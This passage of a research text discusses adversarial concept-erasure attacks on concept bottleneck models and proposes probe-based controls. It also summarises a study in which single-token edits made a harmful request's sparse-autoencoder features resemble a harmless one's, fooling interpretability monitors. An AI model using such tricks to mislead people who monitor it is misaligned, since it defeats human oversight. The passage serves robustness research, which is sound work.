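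Concept probes avoid most of this problem. A probe predicts a concept from a network's frozen features, as the concept layer of a post-hoc CBM does. The researcher fits probes to the black-box twin for all 112 bird concepts and runs the same erasure attack on them as on the CBM's concept scores. If the attack erases "black wings" equally often in both, the fragility comes from the network in general. If the attack succeeds less often on the CBM, training on concepts has protected its scores.

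The probes will start out less accurate, since the linear probes that Koh and colleagues fitted to their standard bird network made nearly three times as many concept errors as an encoder trained on concepts. The attack should therefore use only photographs and concepts that both models classify correctly, and the researcher should report how close each score was to its threshold before the attack. Fitting probes to the wider layer just before the CBM's concept layer would show whether any difference arises in the concept layer or earlier.

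The class constraint may also skew this comparison, because the twin's class prediction does not pass through the probes. An attacker may therefore find it easier to keep the class while flipping a probe in the twin than while flipping a concept in a CBM. Reporting erasure rates with and without the constraint would separate the concept's stability from its influence on the class prediction.

None of the CBM studies in this section ran this control. The nearest evidence comes from language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) attacked concepts that researchers extract from a model after its training. A sparse autoencoder represents a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time, and people then label the features. One of the autoencoders tested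 had about 131,000 features and took its input from layer 30 of Gemma2-9B, an open language model.

The attacker could replace one token (a word or piece of a word) or add one at the end. In the main targeted test, the attacker searched for a token that made the active features of one text resemble those of an unrelated text, such as a harmful request and a harmless one. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap. In other tests, the attacker tried to switch one chosen feature on or off. Li and colleagues found that these small changes manipulated the concepts in most of the scenarios without notably affecting the language model's own activations.

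This suggests that a concept readout can be more fragile than the network beneath it, which would be a problem for post-hoc CBMs. However, the search selected for changes in the concepts, and an attack aimed at the activations might have moved them too. The measures also differ, because a slight shift in the activations can abruptly change the set of active features when several are close to the cutoff. Finally, replacing one token in a text of 10 to 20 tokens can change its meaning, so some of the concept changes may have been correct.

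The language model's answer does not pass through the autoencoder either. Fooling the autoencoder misleads a person or program monitoring the model, but the answer need not change. In a post-hoc CBM, the head would compute the class from the altered concepts.
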